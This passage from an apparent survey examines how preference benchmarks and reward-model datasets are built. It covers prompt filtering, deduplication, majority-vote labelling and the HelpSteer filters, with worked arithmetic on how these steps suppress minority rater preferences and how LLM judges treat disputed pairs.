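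Researchers can choose which part to use. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) publishes a separate ranking for each part, so readers can see whether a model is better at code than at stories. *SPARD* (2026) uses only the creative part, yet to support its choice it cites the 98.6% correlation that Li and colleagues measured in 2024 on a version without creative prompts.

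Scoring instructions can further narrow whose preferences count. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (September 2026) scores each answer on creativity, relevance and language, and defines creativity partly as avoiding clichés. A model that did well on this scale would poorly serve someone who wants a conventional verse for a birthday card.

### WildBench's way of choosing

Lin and colleagues were unhappy with how much of Arena-Hard-Auto was code, and they built WildBench differently. They started with a million conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, and ended with 1,024 tasks. Three language models rated the difficulty of each task, and Lin and colleagues dropped a task only if all three found it easy. They then sampled 1,500 tasks so that the mix of categories, such as coding, planning and creative writing, stayed close to WildChat's. Human reviewers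 removed the nonsensical ones. (Other researchers later proposed removing prompts that divide people as well.)

Keeping the original mix of requests protects popular kinds from a filter that favours code, but it does little for rare ones. Under proportional sampling, a topic that makes up 0.02% of the conversations has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once among 1,024 tasks. BenchBuilder makes a small technical topic much more likely to appear but excludes small topics that aren't technical.

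To vary the tasks in WildBench, Lin and colleagues kept only the last conversation from each device. This rule also comes close to allowing one prompt per person. Someone who had talked to ChatGPT 500 times could contribute no more tasks than someone who had tried it once, so heavy users lost most of their extra weight. WildBench also excludes everything that isn't in English.

### Removing near-duplicates

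Most curators also remove prompts that are nearly the same as one they already have. They usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b, this is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a as an arrow. Two embeddings that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and two at right angles have a similarity of 0.

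The simplest deduplication procedure is greedy. It goes through the prompts in order and keeps each one unless it is too similar to one already kept. The order can change the result. Suppose prompt B is too similar to both A and C, but A and C are not too similar to each other. The procedure keeps only B if B comes first, and otherwise keeps both A and C.

Researchers set the threshold by judgment. Lin and colleagues looked at examples and chose 0.9. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which generates variations on existing test questions, uses 0.85 and justifies it as the conventional choice. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one embedding model may score a pair at 0.9 and another may score the same pair at 0.8.

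Deduplication can reverse the balance between two groups. If ninety of a hundred requests ask for a cover letter in almost the same words and the other ten all ask for different things, deduplication leaves one cover letter request and the ten others. The larger group's share falls from 90% to about 9%, and so does the score of a model that writes excellent cover letters and fails at everything else. The first score estimates how often a user will get a good answer, and the second estimates how many kinds of request the model can handle. Both are reasonable to measure, but readers can't tell which one a benchmark measures if it reports only "accuracy".

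The effect of deduplication also depends on who sent the ninety requests. It removes almost all the weight of ninety people who each sent one, but it corrects a distortion if one person sent them all. Some Arena visitors, for example, have typed "hi" a hundred times. WildBench's rule about devices can distinguish these cases at least roughly, while embeddings of the prompts can't.

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how much deduplication can remove. Their benchmark tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for instance by flattering users or pretending to be human. They found 1,047 candidates in English small talk among 3.2 million WildChat messages. Merging duplicates and applying a threshold of 0.85 removed almost two thirds of these, leaving 368, and a manual check left 322. Some of the candidates removed automatically were probably repeats of the same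 message, because ten filters ran in parallel and more than one could pick it up.

A low threshold suits a test meant to cover many kinds of bad behaviour. But if many lonely users ask a chatbot nearly the same question, such as whether it really cares about them, the benchmark gives that question about the same weight as one that only one user asked. The failure rates that Huang and colleagues publish therefore don't estimate how often users in general encounter these failures.

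### Requests that only look alike

Deduplication helps small groups when their requests are varied and distinct, but it can hurt them when their requests differ from common ones by only a word or two. "Plan a week of cheap family dinners" and "Plan a week of cheap halal family dinners" are similar in wording and mostly similar in meaning. If a hundred such requests include ten for halal food, and the program treats them all as duplicates and keeps one at random, there is a 10% chance that a halal request will represent all hundred and a 90% chance that an ordinary one will. If an ordinary one does, the test has no requests for halal dinners, and a model that puts pork in every plan can pass.

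*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) describes Yorùbá articles on the Baluch people and the Baluchi language that are largely identical despite their different subjects. It compares texts by the share of short word sequences they have in common. *Fine-T2I* (2026) warns that such methods may remove prompts that share a template but differ in meaning, and it uses embeddings instead, with a threshold of 0.8.

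*What is in a name?* (2025) finds that the names of people in a passage can distort its embedding. On one task, which tested whether models could recognise passages with the same meaning, the embedding model that BenchBuilder uses scored 0.12, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 1.00 when the names were anonymised. The task was designed to expose the problem, so the effect on ordinary prompts should be smaller. Still, prompts about the same problem that contain different names may have less similar embeddings than prompts about different problems that contain the same name.

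### FairDeDup

Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, measured how deduplicating photographs affects minorities and tried to reduce the harm. They started from SemDeDup, a method that embeds images, groups them into clusters and looks for near-duplicates within each cluster. From each set of near-duplicates, it keeps the image farthest from the cluster's centre.

FairDeDup changes only which image the program keeps. The curator first lists the kinds of people who should appear. Slyman and colleagues used 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and embedded short captions for each. As the program works through a cluster, it tracks how well the images it has kept match each description. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that best fits the description with the weakest match so far. It does this separately for each cluster, so it can't make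 up for a shortage of female doctors by keeping more female nurses.

Slyman and colleagues tested both methods on images labelled with people's apparent gender, skin tone and age. The table gives the share of people outside the largest category, averaged over ten runs.

| Images | By age | By gender | By skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 44.74% | 32.92% | 51.28% |
| After SemDeDup | 43.62% | 31.91% | 50.46% |
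| After FairDeDup | 44.06% | 32.29% | 51.06% |

Ordinary deduplication lowered the shares of the "minority" gender, age and skin-tone groups by about one percentage point each. FairDeDup recovered roughly 40% of the loss for gender and age and 73% for skin tone. The differences between the methods are too consistent to be chance, but they are small. "Minority" is a loose term for the skin-tone group, which made up just over half of the data.

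The effects on trained models were mixed. Slyman and colleagues trained models on a large web collection of images, using either the full collection or the half left after SemDeDup or FairDeDup, and tested how accurately they recognised people's occupations. The average gap in accuracy between masculine-looking and feminine-looking people was 10.4 percentage points with all the data, 11.3 after SemDeDup and 10.9 after FairDeDup. Between middle-aged and younger people, SemDeDup narrowed the gap from 6.3 points to 5.9, while FairDeDup widened it to 7.5.

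This is indirect evidence about preference tests. Unlike a photograph, which usually shows something about the person in it, a prompt often shows nothing about its writer. The images were also training data, where one percentage point can be millions of items, compared with five prompts in a test of 500. The design could work for text, since a curator could add "has dietary restrictions" to the list of descriptions to keep the prompt about a halal dinner instead of the one about an ordinary dinner. The program would still keep only one of the two, and it would protect only the groups someone had thought to list.

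### Dialects and languages

No published study appears to have measured how clustering, quality scores or deduplication of chat prompts affects speakers of different dialects. The closest evidence concerns the web text that developers use to train models.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages. The makers of C4 had dropped every page containing a word from a list of banned words. This filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

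Those percentages depend on a program that predicts the dialect of a text. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier from the same source and had three native speakers check a sample of its predictions. The speakers found features of African American English in fewer than half of the texts it had labeled as that dialect, and in only 23% of those it was most confident about. Many of the errors were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much real African American English the list removed. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and most of them kept White Mainstream English more often. The evidence for the direction of the bias is therefore fairly convincing, but the size of the bias remains uncertain.

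Many quality filters for web text favor writing that resembles Wikipedia or other edited prose, and *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) argues that every such filter contains assumptions about whose language is good. BenchBuilder instead scores prompts on specificity and complexity, and people can write specific, complex prompts in any dialect. GPT-4-Turbo might still give fewer points to a complex question in informal spelling, though.

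The language filter is a more obvious risk, because Arena-Hard-Auto, WildBench and EUDAIMONIA all remove text that isn't in English. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) found that the language-identification programs of the time did worse on tweets in African American English than on tweets associated with white speakers. If such a program mistakes a prompt for another language, the filter removes it at the first step, before its quality is considered. Newer programs may be better, but Huang and colleagues still had to remove by hand some messages that WildChat had wrongly labelled as English.

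Deduplication could also disadvantage the smaller languages in a multilingual set if the program compared prompts across languages. With embeddings that place translations close together, it might keep an English request and drop the same request in Bulgarian. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) describes deduplicating web pages separately for each language and cites research that this preserves more variety than a single pass over all the data.

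Researchers could test the filter directly by running it on prompts from people who have described their own background and counting whose prompts pass. This would be cheap, since Li and colleagues estimate that scoring 200,000 prompts costs about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo and $45 with an open model.

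## Removing disagreement and keeping the most common answer

After choosing the raters, answers and prompts, a curator has several ratings of each preference pair, and these often conflict. Most tests need one correct answer per pair. Curators have four main ways to get one:

- They store the answer that most raters chose.
- They delete the ratings that lie furthest from the others.
- They delete the pairs on which raters disagreed.
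- They rewrite the instructions until raters give more similar ratings.

Many curators combine several of these methods. Each makes the labels more consistent, usually by giving less weight to raters who disagree with the majority, whether they were careless or wanted something different.

### How often a minority wins the label

Suppose 30% of people always prefer detailed answers and 70% always prefer short ones, and the curator draws raters at random for each pair. With one rater, the detailed answer gets the label 30% of the time. With three raters, it needs at least two votes, which happens with probability

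3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216

With five raters, the answer that a minority of people prefer wins the required three or more votes 16.3% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often a second panel of the same size, drawn from the same people, would choose the same label.

| Raters per pair | Labels that match the 30% minority | Chance that a second panel agrees |
|---|---|---|
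| 1 | 30.0% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 72.7% |
| 7 | 12.6% | 78.0% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 96.6% |

Adding raters makes a majority label more reliable but less representative. If 30% of people want detailed answers, the score of a model that always writes them falls towards zero as the panel grows, even though that 30% share doesn't change. With small panels, some labels match the minority's preference by chance, but nobody can tell which ones unless the curators publish the votes.

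The same arithmetic is the best argument for majority labels. If each pair has a right answer and each rater has a 30% chance of getting it wrong, going from three raters to 25 cuts the share of wrong labels from 21.6% to 1.7%. Whether a larger panel improves the data therefore depends on why raters disagree, which can't be determined from the vote counts alone.

*The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective, particularly in judgments of toxicity and safety. This can't be true of every dataset, because the result depends on who the raters are. If a group makes up 30% of the population but only 10% of the rater pool, it will have a majority on 2.8% of randomly drawn panels of three, compared with 21.6% if the pool matched the population.

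### Dropping disputed pairs

Some curators keep only the pairs on which all raters agree. With three raters and the same 30% minority, this leaves 37% of the pairs (0.7³ + 0.3³). The label matches the minority's preference in 7.3% of those pairs, about a third of its share under majority voting.

Real pairs also differ in how much they divide people. Suppose everyone agrees on half the pairs, and people split evenly on the other half. Three raters will be unanimous on all of the first half but on only a quarter of the second, so keeping only unanimous pairs cuts the share of divisive pairs from 50% to 20%. A model's score on the remaining pairs is a poor measure of how it handles questions that divide its users.

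Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built the original RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, they told the people checking the pairs that "it is better to have fewer samples than contradictory data". They wanted pairs with a verifiable reason to prefer one answer, such as a bug in the other answer's code.

Many of the deletions by Lambert and colleagues are easy to defend. One prompt asked what "MCMA" stood for in an old file-sharing program, and both answers had made something up. Another asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe, and both answers contained factual errors. The researchers also told the checkers not to skip a pair just because the choice was hard, since leaving out hard pairs would make the test artificially easy.

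RewardBench was less strict about taste. 37 of its harder pairs match MT-Bench answers to which GPT-4 had given close but unequal scores. The answers differed mostly in style, such as length, and the checkers accepted GPT-4's ranking as long as there was some reason for it. These labels agree with each other only because they come from a single judge.

There is also a technical reason to avoid disputed pairs. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement limits accuracy on older sets of human preferences to 60–70%. If people split 65/35 on every pair and the set stores one random person's choice, a model that always picks the more popular answer will score about 65%. RewardBench included these older sets at half weight, partly because of the noise, so they made up one ninth of the final score.

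### The HelpSteer filters

Curators can remove disagreement by deleting individual ratings, as Nvidia did in the second version of HelpSteer, a series of datasets that developers use to train reward models. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 raters in the United States scored answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, with three people rating each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the answer, and the curators kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most.

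The company that supplied the raters also removed the ratings of people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the curators dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either of its two answers differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. All the stages together removed about half of the annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

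Wang and colleagues wanted cleaner data because inconsistent ratings can make it harder for a reward model to learn what deserves a high score. They acknowledged that raters can also differ because of "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data. But the limit depends only on how far apart the ratings are, so it removes sincere minority opinions as well as careless ratings.

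Removing people who often disagree with others is riskier still. In the 70/30 example, a careful rater from the majority agrees with another random person 70% of the time. Someone who clicks at random agrees 50% of the time, and a careful rater from the minority 30%. A curator who judged raters by agreement alone would remove the careful minority rater before the random clicker. Real raters are rarely in the minority on every pair, so these differences would usually be smaller. Questions with known answers are a safer way to find careless raters.

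### Five ratings become three

The third version has 40,476 preference pairs, rated by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. As Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe, three to five people compared the two answers to each prompt on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3 | The first answer is much better |
| −2 | The first answer is better |
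| −1 | The first answer is slightly better |
| 1 | The second answer is slightly better |
| 2 | The second answer is better |
| 3 | The second answer is much better |

Raters could not choose 0, but they could mark both answers as invalid, and one such vote removed the pair. For each remaining pair, the curators kept the three closest ratings. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points, and otherwise rounded their average to the nearest whole number.

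Suppose five people give the ratings 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The average of all five is 0, a tie. But the three ratings closest to each other are 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67 and round to 2, so the dataset labels the second answer as better. The two people who preferred the first answer, one of them strongly, have no effect on the label. The curators didn't train their reward models on pairs with a label of 0, so averaging all five ratings would have excluded this pair from training. With their filter, the pair is instead labeled as a clear preference for the second answer.

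The filter can reverse the result. If the ratings are 3, 3, −1, −1 and −1, the average of all five is 0.6, which rounds to a slight preference for the second answer. The three closest ratings are all −1, so the label favours the first. The two strongest preferences are discarded, even though the curators asked raters how strongly they felt. A simple majority vote would also favour the first answer, and one can argue that three people should outvote two.

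The rule about differences of more than 2 points doesn't guard against such cases when a pair has five ratings, because it can never remove one. The scale has no 0, so at least three of any five ratings, even random ones, must be on the same side, and ratings on the same side differ by at most 2 points. The rule can remove only pairs with three or four ratings, such as a pair rated 3, −1 and −2. If two more people rated that pair 3 and 2, it would pass with a label of 3, the strongest possible preference for the second answer.

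### What the agreement figures measure

HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3-Preference both report agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighting penalises large differences between ratings more than small ones. For HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, kappa was 0.465 in the initial collection. It rose to 0.706 after the curators clarified the guidelines, kept the closest ratings and removed some raters, and to 0.791 after they dropped the remaining disputed prompts. HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.890.

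Part of this rise is automatic, because deleting the ratings furthest from the others raises agreement no matter why the raters differed. In the first example above, the three remaining ratings look almost unanimous. Wang and colleagues attribute HelpSteer3's high agreement partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. A kappa calculated before any deletions would better measure how much the raters agreed.

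The better evidence for filtering comes from the reward models. A Llama 3 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8% on RewardBench's main sections, while the same model trained on the first HelpSteer, which had only one rater per answer, scored 66.1%. But on the older sets of human preferences, the HelpSteer2 model scored 66.5% and the first HelpSteer model scored 67.7%.

The gain on RewardBench can't be attributed to filtering alone, because HelpSteer2 also had answers from better models. The older sets are noisy and cover different tasks, so similar scores on them don't prove that filtering has no value. Still, the gain appeared on pairs that curators had selected for having a clear winner. It is good evidence that HelpSteer2 trained models to recognise clearly better answers, but it doesn't show that they became better at predicting what people want when people disagree.

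### Careless raters and factual errors

Curators would still be wrong to treat every unusual rating as a considered opinion. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, a 2026 study of hate-speech labels, criticises majority voting but acknowledges that one dissenting vote out of three may come from someone who misread the post. The study tested only one dataset and one family of models, so it only hypothesises that reward models suffer from the same problem.

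When only one rater disagrees, a curator often can't tell whether that rater misread something or has different tastes. Short written explanations help, and HelpSteer3 required its raters to give one with each rating. A curator can check a claim like "the second answer uses the wrong formula", while "the first answer is too blunt for a condolence letter" expresses a preference.

On factual questions, the rater who disagrees may be the only one who checked. When Berkeley students judged Arena's comparisons again using a search engine, they caught errors that many voters had missed. If two of three raters overlook an invented date, the majority label favors the wrong answer, and deleting the outlying rating removes the only correct rating. The best solution is to check the date, or to drop the pair if nobody can.

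### Instructions and discussion

Curators can also reduce disagreement before they collect the final ratings. To build *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of reward models on prompts with images, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid experts $250 an hour to judge whether answers were correct and which of two was better. In a pilot, some raters marked answers down over ambiguous details, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told raters to focus on major errors and omissions.

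After the changes, all three raters agreed on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%. When raters compared answers, the share of comparisons with no disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. If the same share of people, m, were in the minority on every answer, three raters would all agree with probability 1 − 3m(1 − m). The rise from 61% to 75% would then mean m fell from about 15% to 9%.

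The new instructions probably improved the correctness ratings, since nobody could settle the question about the liquid from the picture. Their effect on preference ratings is harder to interpret. A rater who cares about small details may still dislike an answer with several minor flaws, but is now instructed not to count them. Raters then agree more because they are answering a narrower question, and a curator who publishes only the final agreement rate hides that change.

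Yasunaga and colleagues settled the remaining disagreements about correctness by majority vote. They dropped a comparison if the three raters gave three different verdicts, or if most of them thought the answers were about equal. The test therefore can't measure whether a reward model rates two equally good answers as equal.

Other curators have the raters discuss their differences. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 331 sets of long research reports, ranked using LLM judges' scores. Its curators had three people who held or were studying for PhDs rank the reports in each set independently, then discuss any differences. Agreement rose from 63% to about 85%. The curators discarded the sets that remained in dispute, reasoning that each report might have its own advantages, with no clear winner. They also removed cases where the human ranking completely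 contradicted the LLM judges'.

Discussion makes sense for reports thousands of words long, since one rater can easily miss a section that another noticed. But a rater may also give in to a more confident colleague, and either could produce the rise to 85%. Recording each rater's ranking and reasons before and after the discussion would help distinguish the two.

### One winner among several acceptable answers

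All of these methods assume that each item should have one best answer. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, however, most prompts had more than one answer that at least two thirds of the raters accepted.

One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted an answer with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business custom. A dataset that records one winner per prompt would keep only the practical advice.

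Chua and colleagues counted 625 acceptances. By keeping only the most accepted answer to each prompt, they retained 286 acceptances and discarded the other 339, or 54%. The table shows how this affected the three answers, which usually came from different language models.

| Answer | Acceptances | Prompts with majority support | Prompts won | Acceptances discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 212 | 79 | 57 | 30% |
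| B | 220 | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| C | 193 | 73 | 14 | 80% |

The three answers had similar support, yet A won four times as many prompts as C. A also won more prompts than B, although B had more acceptances. However, 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner, and the choice between tied answers was arbitrary. If ties usually went to the answer listed first, that alone could have put A ahead of B.

The 54% loss is also less serious than it sounds. Each winning answer can have at most three acceptances, so the 107 winners can keep at most 321 of the 625, and any rule that picks one winner per prompt would have discarded at least 49%. Many of the lost acceptances came from people who also accepted the winner. Of the 321 cases of one person judging one prompt, the person accepted the winner in 286 (89%) and rejected all three answers in six. In the remaining 29 (9%), the person accepted at least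 one other answer but not the winner.

A chatbot that always gave the winning answer would have satisfied these raters most of the time. Keeping only that answer is a larger problem for tests, because they would mark the others wrong even when most raters had accepted them. On the workplace prompt, a reward model that preferred the answer about national identity would lose a point, the same penalty as for preferring nonsense.

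A test could instead count every answer with majority support as correct, but this would make it much easier. In this study, 232 of the 321 answers had majority support, so a model choosing at random would be right 72% of the time, compared with 33% if only one answer per question counted. A curator who wants to accept several answers and still distinguish good models from bad ones needs to include more answers that are clearly unacceptable.

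### Keeping the original ratings

Curators can store a final label and also keep the ratings behind it. Three people labelled each item in *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI agents recognise risks. Of the 243 items in the final set, 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had a majority and 11 were tied. Reviewers settled the unresolved cases, but recorded their decisions separately and left the original labels unchanged. With such records, a researcher can score a model on the unanimous items alone, or give it partial credit for agreeing with the one rater who disagreed with the other two.

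Jha found few preference datasets that keep each rater's label, and notes that HelpSteer2 came with combined scores and no information about who gave them. Nobody can tell from such scores alone whether a different filter would have changed the labels, or whether the same people were outvoted each time.

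## Whether disagreement is error, and how automatic judges treat it

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built Community Alignment, later released the individual ratings behind HelpSteer2, together with those from MultiPref. They kept the disputed prompts that HelpSteer2's curators had dropped, because they wanted to know whether raters who disagree have made mistakes or want different things.

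### How often raters split, and over what

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if its raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Requiring strong preferences on both sides lowers these shares to 11% and 15%, respectively.

Mistakes alone could produce a figure like 39%. Suppose everybody prefers the same answer, but each rater picks the wrong one 12% of the time. All four MultiPref raters would then agree on about 60% of pairs (0.88⁴), and the other 40% would look like disagreements.

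Zhang and colleagues therefore read a sample of disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers labelled 50 pairs from each dataset and could assign more than one category to a pair. The table shows six of the categories.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
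| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed things to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Another user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server does, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A third user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer listed some, and the other said there weren't any.

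Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involved unclear requests or individual preferences, such as how long or complex an answer should be. But they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters, and they sorted only disputed pairs. Answers also differ in length on many pairs where everyone agrees, so a difference in length doesn't prove that it caused the dispute. The low share of errors is more informative because it makes it unlikely that most disagreements came from raters overlooking a mistake, though a rater can still click carelessly on a pair with two correct answers.

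Some evidence suggests that people read the answers carefully and still choose differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed seven people 21 pairs of answers on which language models had disagreed. Two people chose the same winner only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time when asked about a single quality, such as which answer was more specific. Careless raters would not agree so often on details. However, 21 pairs is a small sample, and the researchers picked them by hand.

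People agree less about broader qualities. MultiPref's raters also compared the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) used these comparisons to predict each rater's overall preference, including only cases where no quality favored the other answer. Predictions from a rater's own comparisons were wrong 0.6% of the time, while predictions from the average of the other three raters' comparisons were wrong 28.8% of the time. The raters therefore often disagreed about which answer was more helpful, and not just about how much helpfulness mattered. Their judgments of helpfulness probably already reflected a taste for length or detail, which a narrow question about specificity leaves out.

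### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings, and they argue that some of these ratings don't express a preference at all.

In PRISM, the preference dataset whose prompts the Community Alignment team used, one person saw a model answer "Hello" with a friendly offer of help on three occasions and rated the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache got 89 and then 15 from the same person. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes, meaning answers people give because somebody asked, although they have no opinion.

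Other ratings depend on what comes to mind at the time. One rater scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 points and later at 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a different description came to the rater's mind each time.

To find out how common this is, they looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such cases in PRISM, and in 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. The PRISM figure probably overstates the noise, because the two answers were not identical in 71 of its 136 inconsistent cases, and some of them may have deserved different scores.

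Ghafouri and colleagues then classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same, and judged 57% of them to be non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% does not estimate how many ratings in general are meaningless.

Ghafouri and colleagues also removed the least consistent raters from PluriHarms, which reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. They take this as a sign that inconsistent ratings bias the results towards leniency. But a rater who gives nearly every prompt a harm score of 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If this explains much of the gap, the filter removes lenient raters partly because they use the middle of the scale, and some of the reversals happened because their views were lost.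 Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

### Asking the same person twice

Vote counts cannot settle whether disagreement is error, but repeated ratings can help. In every row of this table, 30% of the votes go to a detailed answer and 70% to a short one, but the reason for the split differs from row to row.

| What lies behind the votes | Two people agree | One person repeats their own vote |
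|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the short answer, but 30% of votes are slips | 58% | 58% |
| 25% of people prefer the detailed answer, and 10% of votes are slips | 58% | 82% |
| 30% of people prefer the detailed answer, and nobody slips | 58% | 100% |

If each vote has a probability e of being a slip, one person's two votes match with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). A curator who finds that people repeat their votes 82% of the time can infer a slip rate of 10%, and can then use that rate to find the share m of people who really prefer the detailed answer. If 30% of votes favor that answer, then 0.9m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.3, so m is 25%.

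Ghafouri and colleagues suggest dividing the variance of the ratings in the same way. Here the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Slips account for 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of it, and lasting differences between people account for the remaining 0.12. If the curator treated all of the variance as noise, more than half of what they discarded would be information about what people want.

Asking people to vote again is an imperfect test of consistency, because they may remember their first vote and look more consistent than they are, or they may change their minds for good reasons. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Since 37.5% is exactly three in eight, the sample may have been very small. Shifts of one point are also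 much less worrying than a greeting that goes from 10 to 100.

Repeated ratings also can't show what raters think they are judging. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can rate consistently while judging a different quality.

When nobody has repeated the ratings, the next best evidence that disagreement reflects taste rather than error is a rater's steady lean across many items. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students each read 60 pairs of short stories and chose one story from each pair. One story was by a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and the other was by a model without that training. Two readers agreed only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. But one reader chose the reasoning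 model's story 80% of the time, and another chose it 36.7% of the time. If all seven had shared the average rate of 55.2%, chance would rarely have moved anyone more than 13 points from it, so at least some of these readers had consistently different tastes.

### What judges do when people disagree

Zhang and colleagues gave an LLM judge the instructions used for Arena-Hard-Auto, which allow ties, and recorded how often it named a winner.

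| How the human raters voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when people disagreed as when they agreed. The HelpSteer2 results are less clear. The judge named somewhat fewer winners on diverging pairs overall, but this difference disappears when both sides felt strongly.

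Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call diverging pairs ties, which is debatable. When three raters out of four prefer one answer, a judge that picks it correctly predicts the majority. A tie is also a poor description of a pair in which half of people love an answer and half dislike it, because a pair nobody cares about would get the same verdict. Still, if a judge names winners as often when raters disagree as when they agree, developers can't tell from its verdicts which results are in dispute.

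The judge also favoured some ways of handling possibly harmful or unclear requests over others. On diverging MultiPref pairs where one answer complied with a possibly harmful request and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it preferred refusals that suggested professional help and marked down those that plainly said the model couldn't comply. In a separate test on unclear requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for answers that asked the user what they meant. Some people find such questions annoying and others would rather be asked, so a developer could reasonably choose to have a model ask, but the model would lose points for it.

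### Newer judges

These judges are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer tests of related behaviour suggest that better models have only partly solved the problem.

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol on pairs of short answers in which each answer was better in one way, such as one being more complete and the other more concise. The instructions listed the criteria but did not rank them. The model named a winner in 176 of 400 trials, and in 119 of those its response didn't state which criterion it had put first. When the instructions told it to withhold a verdict whenever each answer was better at something, it named a winner in none of the 400. It also got all 400 control trials right, so it wasn't withholding a verdict on every pair.

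The conflicts in this experiment are between criteria, not people, but people often differ on how to trade completeness against brevity. The result is good evidence that a recent judge can withhold judgment when told to, and often doesn't without that instruction.

Such a rule works only if the judge detects the conflict. Pan and colleagues also used 23 MultiPref pairs for which all four raters agreed that each answer was better in a different way. Under the same rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 trials because it had scored one answer at least as high as the other in every respect.

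A benchmark's answer format may create some of the certainty in its results. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "hard to say". Most models differed from human raters most often when the person picked a side and the model didn't, so automatic judges don't always pick a side when they have another option.

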